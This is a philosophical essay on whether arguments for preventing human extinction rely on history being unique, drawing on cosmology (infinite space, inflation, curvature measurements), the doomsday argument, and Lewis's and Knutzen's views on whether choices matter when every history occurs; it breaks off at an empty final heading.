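# Does Existential Risk Reasoning Depend on History Happening Only Once?

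## Why extinction is thought uniquely bad, and what "only once" can mean

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, and human extinction is the clearest case. Philosophers who study such events often argue that preventing them should rank above almost every other goal. They usually picture a world with one humanity, one future, and no second attempt if things go wrong. Several theories in physics and philosophy conflict with that picture. For instance, if space is infinite, it very probably holds other planets exactly like Earth, with people exactly like us, and some of those people survive whatever happens here. Whether that would make our extinction less bad depends on the assumptions behind the case for preventing it, which differ from one version of the case to another.

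### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Many later writers start from the definition in philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his definition, which covers two kinds of threat. One is the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, and the other is a drastic and lasting loss of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

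Both definitions cover more than extinction. Ord includes a permanent worldwide collapse of civilisation and a bad political order that can't be escaped. Neither definition is limited to our biological species. If our descendants evolve into something else, or build successors who can act on moral reasons, Ord counts those successors as part of humanity. The word "premature" matters because only an early end is a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. As Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the universe will eventually run down and end all life anyway.

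### Parfit's comparison and the expected-value argument

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone would dispute that each is worse than the one before, but people disagree about which difference is greater. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He believed that the difference between the 99% war and the total one was "very much greater".

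His reason was that most of civilisation's possible history is still ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second (five thousand years out of a billion comes to about 0.4 seconds). A war that killed everyone would eliminate the rest of that history. The comparison with a war that 1% survive assumes that the survivors could carry history on.

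Parfit expected two groups to support his view. Classical utilitarians would object to extinction because it would reduce the sum of happiness. Others think the mere sum has little value and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": science, art, and progress towards a just world community. For them, extinction is terrible because the highest achievements would have come later. The two groups may well disagree about whether duplicates elsewhere make extinction here less bad. Happiness on a distant planet does not reduce the amount lost here, but someone who wants the greatest works to exist *somewhere* might take comfort from a distant civilisation that produces them.

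The utilitarian version has since become a calculation of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Risk-neutral totalism is the view that an option is as good as the expected total value it produces, wherever and whenever that value occurs. Suppose that N people will live in the future if humanity survives, that their lives will be good on the whole, and that a policy reduces the probability of extinction by one in a million. On this view, the policy is worth N/1,000,000 good lives.

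Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, estimate that N is at least 10^15, a quadrillion. They assume a 1% chance that ten billion people will live per century for a billion years, a total of 10^17 people. On this estimate, cutting the risk by one in a million, too little for anyone to notice, has the same expected value as a billion additional good lives. They regard the figure as conservative. If people settled 0.01% of the Milky Way's solar systems, each with Earth's present population, for a billion years, the total would be 10^24.

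Each input is open to dispute. Greaves herself lists several possible objections. One might hold that failing to create happy people harms nobody, that reducing suffering takes strong priority over adding happiness, or that humans do so much damage to other animals that their early extinction would be a net gain. Those disputes arise even if human history happens only once. The multiplication also rests on an unstated assumption that the world in which we die out has zero value, or at least a fixed value that our survival would add to.

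### Three claims inside "only once"

*The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* (2026) ties the importance of history to the realisation that far more is possible than will ever happen. On that view, choices matter because some outcomes will never occur unless somebody brings them about. The once-only assumption, that human history has a single instance, belongs to the same outlook and combines three claims.

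- *Uniqueness*: no other history like ours exists anywhere in reality.
- *No return*: nothing like humanity will arise again after we die out.
- *No replacement*: if we die out, nobody else will produce the value we would have produced.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. Suppose there is a duplicate Earth so far away that no signal can ever pass between us. Uniqueness is then false, but if we die out, nothing like us might ever arise again, and our part of the universe might stay empty. The people on the other Earth would live the same lives whether or not we died out.

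Suppose that humans die out and, fifty million years later, the descendants of raccoons build cities. Bostrom raised the general possibility of a substitute species in 2009. "Like humanity" here means intelligent and able to act for moral reasons, so no return is false, but uniqueness still holds because raccoon history would look nothing like ours. Even if no return is false, most of the value could stay lost, for example if the raccoons never get past farming before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. (An exact repetition of human history at a later date would make both uniqueness and no return false.) The two definitions also give different results in this case. Raccoons are Earth-originating intelligent life, so that life still has a future under Bostrom's definition, read literally, whereas under Ord's, humanity's potential is gone. For this reason, Convergence Analysis prefer to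 speak of "humanity or its descendants".

Replacement can also come from outside. Aliens quite unlike us might already exist and settle the galaxy if we left it empty. Humanity would still be unique and never return, but somebody would use the stars we would have used, perhaps well. Greaves holds that an unrelated civilisation far away does not stop our extinction from being a catastrophe, because the absolute loss matters, not the share of all the value in the cosmos. But if a species with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling takes over from humans, its arrival need not be a catastrophe at all. Convergence Analysis accepts that, oddly, an existential catastrophe as Ord defines it might in theory not be very bad. It doubts that this should change priorities much in practice, but that judgement depends on how common such successors are and what they would do with the space.

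### Four ways for history to happen more than once

Four kinds of theory put pressure on these claims.

- *Infinite space*: if space goes on for ever with matter spread throughout it, every history that physics allows takes place in some region, ours included.
- *Many worlds*: on this reading of quantum mechanics, when a quantum event has several possible outcomes they all occur, each in its own branch of reality, and a number attached to the branch, its branch weight, plays the role of its probability.
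- *Cycles*: the universe, or time itself, may go through one round after another, so that something like human history comes about again.
- *Simulations*: an advanced civilisation might run ancestor simulations, detailed computer simulations of an earlier period with conscious inhabitants, and our history might be one run among many.

In *Every History*, Knutzen counts versions of the first three among the theories on which every physically possible finite history actually occurs. He argues only that physicists take these theories seriously enough for their ethical consequences to deserve attention, not that any of them is true.

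### What repeats, and what we can reach

Philosophers distinguish a type, which is a kind of thing, from its tokens, which are particular instances of it. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter "a". A duplicate is a person, planet or civilisation elsewhere that is exactly or almost exactly like one here, and so is another token of the same type. This distinction is needed to state claims about infinite space accurately. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin say in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that everything that could happen to you will happen to some duplicate of you, but that this is very different from its happening to *you*. Extinction here destroys one token, but the type survives if some duplicates do.

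*Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* asks whether a second copy of something adds as much value as the first, so that a cosmos in which everything happens twice would be twice as good. A totalist has to say yes if the total value is finite and positive. Someone who values a symphony for its pattern may see little gain in a second planet where an identical composer writes identical notes.

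It also matters where the tokens are. A local history is everything that happens in one bounded region, and Knutzen suggests a region the size of our observable universe. The affectable region, the part of the universe that our actions could causally influence, is smaller because the accelerating expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of range. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) measures this in "conformal" time, which is adjusted for expansion so that light covers the same present-day distance in every unit. The Big Bang is at zero, today is at 46.2 billion years and the infinite future is at 62.9 billion. Light that leaves Earth now can therefore reach only objects that today lie within 16.7 billion light-years, the difference between the last two figures. We can see matter that now lies up to 46.2 billion light-years away, so the affectable region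 is about a twentieth of the observable universe by volume.

These figures assume that dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Knobe and colleagues note that if dark energy fades away, there is no limit to how far we could travel. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that even the smaller region contains about 10^22 stars.

Everyone who exists whatever we do makes up the background population. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, include past people and animals as well as faraway aliens, and duplicates beyond our reach belong there too. With this idea it becomes easier to see what the expected-value argument needs. Let V be the value of our future if we survive, R the value that others would create in our place if we did not, and B the value of the background. The loss from extinction is then

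(V + B) − (R + B) = V − R.

B drops out, so for a totalist in a finite universe it makes no difference whether the background contains a million duplicate Earths or none. R matters instead, and "no return" and "no replacement" are both reasons to think R is small.

The cancellation depends on value being additive, meaning that the value of a world is the sum of separate contributions from each individual. Average utilitarians reject this, because they judge a world by the average welfare of everyone in it. Tarsney and Thomas give a case with ten billion people at welfare 1. One option raises them all to 2, and the other adds new people at 1.5. An average utilitarian will prefer the first option, however many people the second adds. But if there are also ten trillion people in the background at welfare 0, and the second option adds one trillion people, the first option gives an average of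 about 0.002 and the second about 0.14, so the average utilitarian prefers the second. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the background grows, average utilitarians come to value each extra life by how far its welfare exceeds the background average, so the number of people added matters. A crowded universe can therefore make extinction matter *more* to average utilitarians.

The cancellation also requires B to be finite. If B is infinite, the subtraction is undefined, and totalism seems to imply that no act is better than another, because total value is infinite either way. This problem is called infinitarian paralysis. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that plausible repairs to totalism let us reason as if only the finite part we can affect existed.

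B could also become relevant again because our choices may be evidence about what happens beyond the affectable region, even though we cannot cause anything there. Under causal decision theory, only what an act causes should count in its favour, whereas under evidential decision theory, what the act is evidence for counts as well. The standard test is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that the million is there, but does not cause it to be there. Evidential theorists usually take only the closed box, while causal theorists take both.

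Duplicates raise a similar issue. Knobe and colleagues imagine a novelist choosing between working on his book and watching television, while infinitely many exact copies of him face the same choice. If he works on the book, that is evidence that most of his copies do too. Knobe and colleagues set this complication aside by assuming causal decision theory. Without that assumption, a civilisation that takes care to avoid extinction gains evidence that its duplicates do too, and the stakes of its choice extend beyond what it can causally affect.

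So if history is not unique, the stakes of extinction might be lower, the same or higher, depending on what one values and how one makes decisions. We have to ask the same about the other two claims, no return and no replacement, by identifying which of the three claims each step depends on in each reason people give for preventing extinction.

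## Why an infinite universe would contain other Earths

The argument for duplicates of Earth starts from infinite space, which has room for infinitely many regions the size of our observable universe. Quantum mechanics allows only finitely many distinguishable local histories in a region of that size. Each has a nonzero probability, and what happens in one region doesn't affect distant regions. So every possible history, including ours, very probably occurs in infinitely many places.

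The cosmologist George Ellis and his colleague G. B. Brundrit published an early version of this argument in 1979. According to Soler Gil and Alfonseca's *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013), Ellis and Brundrit assumed that space is infinite and much the same everywhere, so it contains infinitely many planets. They also assumed that life on Earth would still have had some chance of arising if the temperature or density had been slightly different. On these assumptions, life based on DNA arises on infinitely many planets. DNA molecules can't be arbitrarily long, so only finitely many kinds of organism are possible, and each kind appears again and again.

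Ellis and Brundrit used classical physics, in which quantities such as position vary continuously, so two planets can differ in the millionth decimal place. There are enough possible histories that each planet could have its own, even if there are infinitely many planets. Soler Gil and Alfonseca go further, arguing that even an *almost* identical history has probability zero, because the near-duplicates of our history fill a finite volume within an infinite space of possibilities. But the same reasoning would give probability zero to any finite range of outcomes, including a planet with oceans, so the argument fails. The objection therefore works against exact duplicates in a classical universe, but not against close ones.

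### Why the number of histories is finite

In *Many worlds in one* (2001), Garriga and Vilenkin use quantum mechanics to argue that exact duplicates exist. They divide a region of space and time into small cells, and the possible values of each physical quantity, such as energy or charge, into bins. A history is a list of which bin each quantity falls into in each cell. In classical physics, the cells and bins could be arbitrarily small. But in quantum mechanics, histories that are too similar interfere with each other, so it makes no sense to say that one happened rather than the other. Only histories that do not interfere ("decoherent" histories) count as separate possibilities, which sets a minimum size for the cells and bins.

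With one quantity, ten cells and two bins, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible histories. Garriga and Vilenkin estimate that a region like our observable universe has at most about e^(10^244) possible histories from the time it became transparent to light until today. They think that using more realistic, atom-sized cells would lower the exponent 244 to below 150. Their argument requires only that the number of histories be finite.

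The number of possible histories is finite only if every quantity stays within limits, and gravity makes that doubtful, since matter in a collapsing black hole can keep getting denser. Garriga and Vilenkin suggest putting all densities above an enormous threshold into a single bin, because no observer could tell them apart. They also appeal to a limit, still conjectural, on the entropy of any finite region, which would cap the number of its quantum states. Soler Gil and Alfonseca reply that black holes affect our history (the Milky Way turns around one) and that every history passed through extreme densities at the Big Bang. But a black hole's pull on distant stars depends on its mass, not on the details of its interior, and Garriga and Vilenkin start counting well after the Big Bang. Even so, they describe their argument as "far from being a rigorous proof".

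### Why every history occurs, and how far away

Finitely many histories in infinitely many regions guarantee only that *some* history repeats. An endless series of dice rolls could begin with a six and then show nothing but ones. To conclude that ours repeats, we need it to have the same nonzero probability in each region, independently of the others. In quantum mechanics, any history that respects exact laws such as the conservation of energy has a nonzero probability. Regions also start out almost alike, with small random differences. Neighbouring regions are slightly correlated, but Garriga and Vilenkin can use only widely separated regions, of which there are still infinitely many.

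Let p be the probability that a region has a history exactly like ours. The chance that none of n independent regions does is (1 − p)^n. If n is 1/p, this is about 37%. If n is ten times larger, it is about 0.005%, and as n grows without limit it goes to zero, however small p is. The same calculation applies to the regions beyond any given distance, so there is no farthest duplicate. An infinite universe with only one Earth is conceivable but has probability zero, like a fair coin landing heads forever.

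Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, estimated how far away the duplicates are. He calculates that a region the size of the observable universe, at temperatures up to 100 million degrees, has room for roughly 10^115 protons. Each of these places can be full or empty, which gives 2^(10^115) arrangements. One would have to search about that many regions to expect a match, so the nearest identical region should be around 10^(10^115) metres away. The exponent is so large that using light-years instead of metres makes no visible difference. By comparison, the edge of the observable universe is about 4 × 10^26 metres away.

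A duplicate of you should be much nearer, at about 10^(10^29) metres. At about 10^(10^91) metres there should be a duplicate of everything within 100 light-years of us, whose inhabitants will have the same experiences as we do for the next century. Tegmark thinks the true distances are probably shorter, because his method treats all arrangements of matter as equally likely, whereas planet formation and the evolution of life make some more likely than others.

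### How inflation could make space infinite

Ellis and Brundrit assumed infinite space. Knobe and colleagues derive it from inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded extremely fast. "False vacuum", an unstable high-energy state with repulsive gravity, caused this expansion. It decays at random into ordinary matter and radiation, earlier in some places than in others. For people living in a region where it has decayed, that decay was the Big Bang.

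In most versions of the theory, the false vacuum grows faster than it decays. For example, if half of it decays in the time it takes to double in width, the doubling multiplies the volume by eight and the decay halves it, leaving four times as much false vacuum as at the start. So inflation stops in one place after another but never everywhere, which physicists call eternal inflation. The places where it has stopped form "island universes".

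An island universe can be infinite inside even if everything around it is finite, because time is measured differently inside and outside. Seen from outside, the island is finite at any moment and keeps growing as more false vacuum decays at its edge. People inside measure time from the Big Bang in their own region, which is when the false vacuum decayed there. For them, "now" includes every place where the same amount of time has passed since the local decay, even places whose decay is still in the far future by the outside clock. Because the island never stops growing, there are infinitely many such places.

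In *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation*, Kleban and Schillo (2012) distinguish two forms of eternal inflation. In false-vacuum eternal inflation, bubbles of ordinary space form within the false vacuum. In slow-roll eternal inflation, the field that drives the expansion slides down a gentle slope towards its resting value, but random quantum jolts are large enough to keep pushing it back up in some places. The two forms predict different curvatures for the space we can see, so measuring curvature can help test them.

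### What the measurements show

Closed space, like a higher-dimensional version of the surface of a ball, is finite. Flat space and open space (which curves the opposite way) are infinite in their simplest forms, although flat space could be finite if it joined up with itself like a doughnut. Tegmark reported that searches had found no support for such a shape.

Cosmologists describe the curvature of space with a number, Ω_K, which is zero for flat space, positive for open space and negative for closed space. Kleban and Schillo calculate that a value above 0.0001 would rule out slow-roll eternal inflation in our past, but not the false-vacuum form. A value below −0.0001 would rule out both. They add that we see only a finite part of space, so any claim about its overall shape is an extrapolation.

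Current measurements are about ten times too coarse for that test. Chen and Zaldarriaga (2025), in *It's All Ok*, discuss a value of 0.0023 ± 0.0011 from combining the galaxy survey DESI with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) gives 0.0021 ± 0.0011. Both are about two standard deviations from flat, which is weak evidence for an open universe. The related *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found 2.4 standard deviations, but a different treatment of the microwave data reduced this to below two.

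Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, left out the microwave background and compared supernovae with DESI distances. They also found a mild preference for an open universe, but their curvature values, between 0.22 and 0.33, were a hundred times larger than the other estimates and had correspondingly larger errors. When they dropped the nearer supernovae, the preference weakened, and in one of three samples it reversed. Earlier data from the Planck satellite had favoured a closed universe. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) treats Planck as the historical outlier and finds no robust evidence of curvature in most measurements of the later universe.

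So space may well be flat, and if the recent hint is real, it suggests that space is open. Neither result threatens the argument for duplicates, but a closed universe would. If Ω_K were −0.001, which is less than one current error bar from zero, space would hold only about 4,500 regions the size of the observable universe, far too few to expect a second Earth.

### How secure inflation is

Inflation has dominated cosmology for forty years, but Sutter (2026), in *Why Can't the Universe Be Cyclic?*, notes that even some of its original developers deny that it is a proper theory. In *Theories of Anything*, Steinhardt (2014), who helped develop inflation early on, wants to retire the idea that the laws of physics vary at random from one distant region to another, because we could then explain or predict nothing we observe. His objection counts against eternal inflation, which in many versions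 produces both varying laws and duplicate Earths. It doesn't directly count against the duplicates, since they need only the same laws with different starting conditions.

The recent disputes over data concern particular models of inflation and involve the "tilt", a number that describes how the strength of the earliest density differences changes with scale. *Inflation in a nutshell* (2026) reports that newer data raise the estimated tilt to about 0.974, which fits poorly with Starobinsky inflation, one of the simplest and most popular models. According to *Reheating matters* (2026), the microwave data alone still fit that model. The mismatch appears only when DESI's results are included, and those are themselves in some tension with the microwave background.

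Afshordi (2026) says in *Sharper Eyes to see Universe's First Instant* that he and his colleagues could disfavour Starobinsky inflation, at roughly 95% confidence, only by fixing certain properties of neutrinos at their standard values. When they let these properties vary, the data ruled out none of the inflation models they tested (*Current and Future Constraints on the Primordial Power Spectrum*, 2026). Future telescopes could rule out some or all of them.

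Even if these measurements clearly favored one model, they would not settle whether space is infinite. They test the last stretch of inflation before our Big Bang, and an eternal phase would have left traces on scales far larger than we can see. To conclude from the model that space is infinite, we would have to trust its equations well beyond the range where anyone had checked them.

In 2003 Tegmark called regions beyond our horizon, with all their duplicates, "rather uncontroversial", but he has since become less confident. In *Infinity*, Tegmark (2014) points out that nobody has direct evidence of anything infinite. A rubber band seems able to stretch forever, but it is made of atoms and eventually snaps. If space has a similar limit, inflation would produce an enormous but finite universe. He hopes space does have such a limit, mainly because infinity makes it hard to say how probable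 anything is.

### Frequencies in an infinite universe

The fraction of an infinite set that has some property depends on the order in which you count its members. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, every second whole number is even. If you list two odd numbers before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, every number still appears exactly once, but only every third number is even. Cosmologists call this the measure problem. If infinitely many civilisations survive and infinitely many die out, dividing one infinity by the other does not give the fraction that survive.

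To define the frequency of life, Knobe and colleagues fix the order in which planets are counted. They work out what fraction of the planets in a sphere of space have life, then let the sphere grow. Because matter is spread evenly on large scales, the fraction approaches a limit, which is the same wherever the sphere is centred. They define the frequency of life as that limit.

Defined this way, frequency matches quantum probability for the same reason that a fair coin lands heads about half the time over many tosses. If every planet that was exactly like Earth 300 million years ago had a 30% chance of developing mammals, the share that did so among 100 such planets would typically be within about five percentage points of 30%. Among a million, it would typically be within about 0.05 points, and in the limit it would be exactly 30%. Every possible history happens, but some happen far more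 often than others. If civilisations exactly like ours have a 10% chance of destroying themselves this century, a tenth of them will do so.

Counting within growing spheres works inside one island universe, where people can agree on a clock, but not for eternal inflation as a whole. If we counted everything that exists up to some moment on an outside clock, most of the regions counted would have formed just before that moment, because the inflating volume grows so fast. Their civilisations would have had no time to grow old, so long-lived civilisations would look rare merely because of where the count stopped. A different clock would give a different answer, and in 2014 Tegmark wrote that years of work had produced no consensus on the right one. Knobe and colleagues avoid the problem by staying inside a single island, which is a natural choice but not the only one possible.

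A finite universe of any size has no measure problem, and several of the conclusions about duplicates do not require infinity. If space were finite but much wider than 10^(10^115) metres, we should still expect exact duplicates of Earth, and uniqueness would still be false. Infinity is needed for the stronger claims that every possible history is certain to occur, that each occurs infinitely often, and that the universe contains infinite value. A universe too small for exact duplicates could still contain many civilisations, which is enough to change an old argument about how soon ours will end.

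### The doomsday argument with many civilisations

Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, introduces the classic doomsday argument with an urn. The urn contains either ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, or a million balls, numbered 1 to 1,000,000, and you think the two are equally likely. You draw number 7. The chance of that was one in ten if the urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million, so you should now be 99.999% sure that it holds ten.

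The doomsday argument treats your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, as such a draw. About 70 billion people were born before you. Suppose humanity will be either short-lived, with 200 billion people in total, or long-lived, with 200 trillion. Suppose also that you initially think these equally likely. A rank near 70 billion is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. The probability that we are short-lived therefore rises from 50% to 99.9%.

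This reasoning leaves out everyone in other civilisations. Suppose there are many, half of them short-lived and half long-lived, with the same two sizes. Before you know your birth rank, you should expect to be in a long-lived one, because nearly everybody is. If f(S) and f(L) are the frequencies of short-lived and long-lived civilisations, and N_S and N_L the numbers of people in each, the probability that yours is short-lived is

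N_S f(S) / (N_S f(S) + N_L f(L)) = 1/1,001,

or about 0.1%. Then you learn that your rank is about 70 billion. As before, this favours the short-lived kind by a factor of a thousand, and the probability goes back to 50%.

Every civilisation, short-lived or long-lived, has exactly one person with your birth rank. If half of civilisations are short-lived, then half of those people live in short-lived ones, so the chance that you do is a half. In general, the chance is f(S), the frequency of short-lived civilisations, and you can't learn anything about the fate of ours in particular from your birth rank.

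### Universal doomsday

But nobody knows f(S), and birth rank is evidence about it. Suppose that either 10% or 90% of all civilisations are long-lived, and you think these equally likely. In both cases most people live late in long-lived civilisations, but early people like us make up about one in 100 people in the first case and only one in 900 in the second. Finding yourself among them should raise your confidence in the first case from 50% to 90%. Your estimate of our own chance of lasting then falls from 50% to 18%. Knobe and colleagues call this "universal doomsday", because we learn that civilisations in general tend to end early, and so that ours probably will.

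How bad the news is depends on what one believed beforehand. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, first treat every possible fraction of long-lived civilisations as equally likely. If long-lived civilisations are R times as large as short-lived ones, the chance that ours will last is then

1/ln R − 1/(R − 1).

For R = 1,000 this gives 14%, and for R = 1,000,000 it gives 7%. The classic argument would give 0.1% and 0.0001%.

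Other starting assumptions give lower chances of survival. Suppose civilisations face three independent threats, and every survival rate is equally likely for each threat. The chance of surviving all three starts at 12.5% and falls to about 0.07% when R is a billion. Or suppose each threat destroys half of the civilisations that meet it, and the number of threats is unknown, with each further threat three-quarters as likely as the one before. The chance of survival is then about four in a million. In this case there could be very many threats, and our early birth rank makes that much more probable. If all civilisations must share the same fate, the classic argument applies in full, because such a universe is no different from a single civilisation.

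The argument matters for choosing which risks to work on because it gives us reason to worry more about dangers to civilisations in general, but not about dangers specific to Earth. Knobe and colleagues use asteroids as an example. Whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth has nothing to do with other civilisations, so birth rank gives no reason to worry about it more. But solar systems like ours may generally contain more asteroids than astronomers have detected. That would shorten the lives of civilisations everywhere, so we should think it more likely than we otherwise would. Similarly, we should take more seriously the possibility that explosions of nearby stars are deadlier than we believe, but we should not worry more that a specific star will explode.

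### The self-indication objection

This reasoning changes if your existence is itself evidence. According to the self-indication assumption, you should think a universe more probable the more observers it contains, because you had more chances to exist in it. In the example above, the universe with 90% long-lived civilisations has about nine times as many people per civilisation as the one with 10%. Your existence therefore favours it by a factor of about nine, but your early birth rank favours the other by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the probability returns to 50%. The same cancellation removes every form of the doomsday argument.

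Bostrom's case of the "presumptuous philosopher" is the best-known objection to the self-indication assumption. Physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. When they are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find this conclusion absurd, but the assumption seems to imply it.

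Gerig accepts a version of the self-indication assumption and still expects doom. He imagines a fixed pool of possible people, from which each birth is a random draw. More births make you more likely to be drawn, until the universe is so large that every possible person is almost certain to exist somewhere. Beyond that size, adding more people no longer raises your chance of existing, so nothing offsets your early birth rank and the universal doomsday conclusion returns. His argument assumes that the same possible person can be born many times in different places, which someone who counts each duplicate as a separate person would reject. Gerig and colleagues report that they disagree among themselves about the self-indication assumption, and they calculate what follows if it is false.

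## Does our choice matter if every possible history happens somewhere?

If every possible history happens somewhere, some Earths survive this century and others don't, whatever we do on ours. Our choices can seem to determine only which kind of Earth we live on. Philosophers first discussed this worry in the 1970s and 1980s, in a dispute about possible worlds rather than cosmology.

### Lewis's worlds and the charge of indifference

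The American philosopher David Lewis defended modal realism, the view that for every way a world could be, there is a world that is that way. On this view, each world is as real as ours, and none affects another. Lewis held that "actual" works like "here". People in every world are right to call their own world actual, and no world is actual in any deeper sense.

Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, objected that we don't think of actuality this way. We don't believe that Henry Kissinger differs from the Wizard of Oz only in his relation to us. A fictional character's sorrows may move us, but we don't think it is bad that evils occur in a merely possible world, although it would be bad if they were actual. If Lewis is right, any evil I refrain from committing happens in some other world anyway, and its victims are as real as anyone here. Adams asked what would then be wrong with committing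 it, and doubted that Lewis's theory could give an ethically satisfying answer.

Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, replied in a section called "A Road to Indifference?". He accepted that the sum of good and evil across all the worlds is fixed, but he thought this troubled only an especially pure kind of utilitarian, who wants to maximise the good no matter where it occurs or who receives it. Most wants are not so impartial. Someone who wants to go on living doesn't merely want somebody in some world to go on living. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, compares a lottery player who still wants to win even though she knows that if she doesn't, someone else will.

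Lewis took the same view of morality, holding that the evils of other worlds are not our moral concern. He thought an ethics of our own world was "quite universalistic enough" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*). Lewis called our moral aims egocentric, but Nolan explains that he used the word broadly, to include concern for one's family, one's country or the inhabitants of one's planet.

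The reply works, but Cresswell finds it a strange thing to say about morality. People sometimes respond to poverty abroad by saying that we are responsible for our own, and this is a substantive moral position that others reject. A defence of modal realism that depends on that position will not persuade them.

Mark Heller renewed the attack in *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003), with a case that Cresswell quotes at length. Only Roz can save Righty, a child drowning on Earth, and only Lisa can save Lefty, a child drowning on a distant planet. Each woman's decision begins with the spin of one electron in her brain, and a law of nature guarantees that the two electrons always have opposite spins. So if Roz saves Righty, Lisa lets Lefty drown, and if Roz walks away, Lisa saves Lefty. Heller thinks Roz may have no clear obligation to save Righty. He argues that modal realism puts us in her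 position, since whatever we do, a counterpart in another world does the opposite. But we obviously must save drowning children, so he concludes that modal realism is false.

Cresswell answers that Heller has misread the theory. For a modal realist, "my counterpart saves the child" means only "I could have saved the child". That I could have saved her makes me blameworthy for letting her drown, because nobody can blame me for failing to do the impossible. Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, offers a different defence. My saving a child may be evidence that my counterpart doesn't save one, but it doesn't cause my counterpart's failure. Lewis was a causal decision theorist, so by his own standards he should say that the act makes a difference and that I ought to save the child.

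Cresswell's defence doesn't help if the other histories are physically real parts of our own universe. He accepts that the moral consequences might follow if Lewis's worlds were disconnected regions of the actual world. Duplicates in infinite space live in such regions. A duplicate who saves a child is another person far away, not a way of describing what I could have done.

Heller's case is troubling because Roz's choice and Lisa's are linked, so a child drowns on one planet whenever a child is saved on the other. But distant regions of infinite space develop independently. If you pull a child out of a river, no child elsewhere drowns as a result, and the duplicates who were going to save their children still save them.

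Knobe and colleagues also contrast Lewis's worlds with an infinite universe. Lewis's worlds together include every possibility and could not have included anything else, so it makes no sense to say that reality as a whole would be better if you gave your money to a bird charity than to the Nazi Party. An infinite universe could have been different, because our region of it could have gone differently. Someone who believes in eternal inflation can therefore still say that the universe would be better if we did one thing rather than another, provided that "better" doesn't mean "containing a larger total". Knutzen thinks even this is a mistake.

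### Knutzen's argument

The argument that Knutzen calls "Every History" has three premises.

1. *The every history hypothesis*: the universe contains all physically possible finite histories.
2. *The powerlessness hypothesis*: nothing we ever do affects which finite histories are actual.
3. To change the moral quality of the world as a whole, an act must change which history is actual, or which histories are.

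It follows that nothing we do changes the moral quality of the world as a whole. Knutzen's conclusions for ethics depend on the universe being infinite and on Every History being true in that case.

In Knutzen's main example, a woman called Ayumi needs help that you can easily give. If you help her, she is better off than she would have been, so you are what he calls a *local* difference-maker. To be a *global* difference-maker, you would have to change the overall pattern of histories, for example by changing how often people like you help people like her. Suppose your duplicates help Ayumi's duplicates two-thirds of the time. According to Knutzen, deep physical laws explain that ratio, and your decision doesn't change it. Your choice is "self-locating rather than world-determining". By helping, you settle that you live in one of the histories in which Ayumi gets help, but all of those histories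 would have occurred anyway.

Knutzen applies this to extinction. In some regions of an infinite universe, humans died out in the late Pleistocene, before farming began. In others they die out early in the 22nd century, or late in the 567th, or they last for billions of years and spread life through their part of the cosmos. Sidgwick wrote of judging value from "the point of view of the universe", which gives no place or person special importance. Knutzen can't see why anyone should care, from that point of view, which of these histories is ours.

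The first of Knutzen's three conclusions is that our lives are globally insignificant. He borrows the philosopher Guy Kahane's idea that a thing's importance within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the value in that domain. On this view, humans might have enormous cosmic importance if they were the only intelligent beings in the universe. In an infinite universe they have none, though they matter as much as ever locally. Knutzen thinks that most of what gives a life meaning does not depend on global significance, including projects and relationships that are worthwhile in themselves.

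The second conclusion concerns any principle requiring us to promote value. Utilitarians hold such principles, but most of their opponents also accept some duty to do good. If nobody can improve the world as a whole, nobody can follow a principle that requires it. The principle should instead be, in Knutzen's words, "Promote value around here!" He allows "around here" to cover the whole affectable region, which can be very large.

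His third conclusion is that Every History seriously challenges impersonal consequentialism, the view that acts are right because they promote value, judged from no particular location. He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because he is more confident that we have reason to help people in need than he is of any premise in an argument against it. He thinks ethics requires a "view from here", a perspective tied to the agent's own local history.

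Non-consequentialists can already explain why our local history matters, whatever happens elsewhere. Slavery wrongs the person enslaved, however many slaves there are in distant galaxies. Johann Frick and Samuel Scheffler have given reasons of this general kind for preserving humanity. Consequentialists can also give special weight to what happens here. Some already let each agent rank outcomes from her own standpoint, and Knutzen suggests that they could do something similar for her local history. He doesn't claim that his challenge is decisive, and he allows that impersonal consequentialism may still be the best theory available.

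### Does every choice go both ways somewhere?

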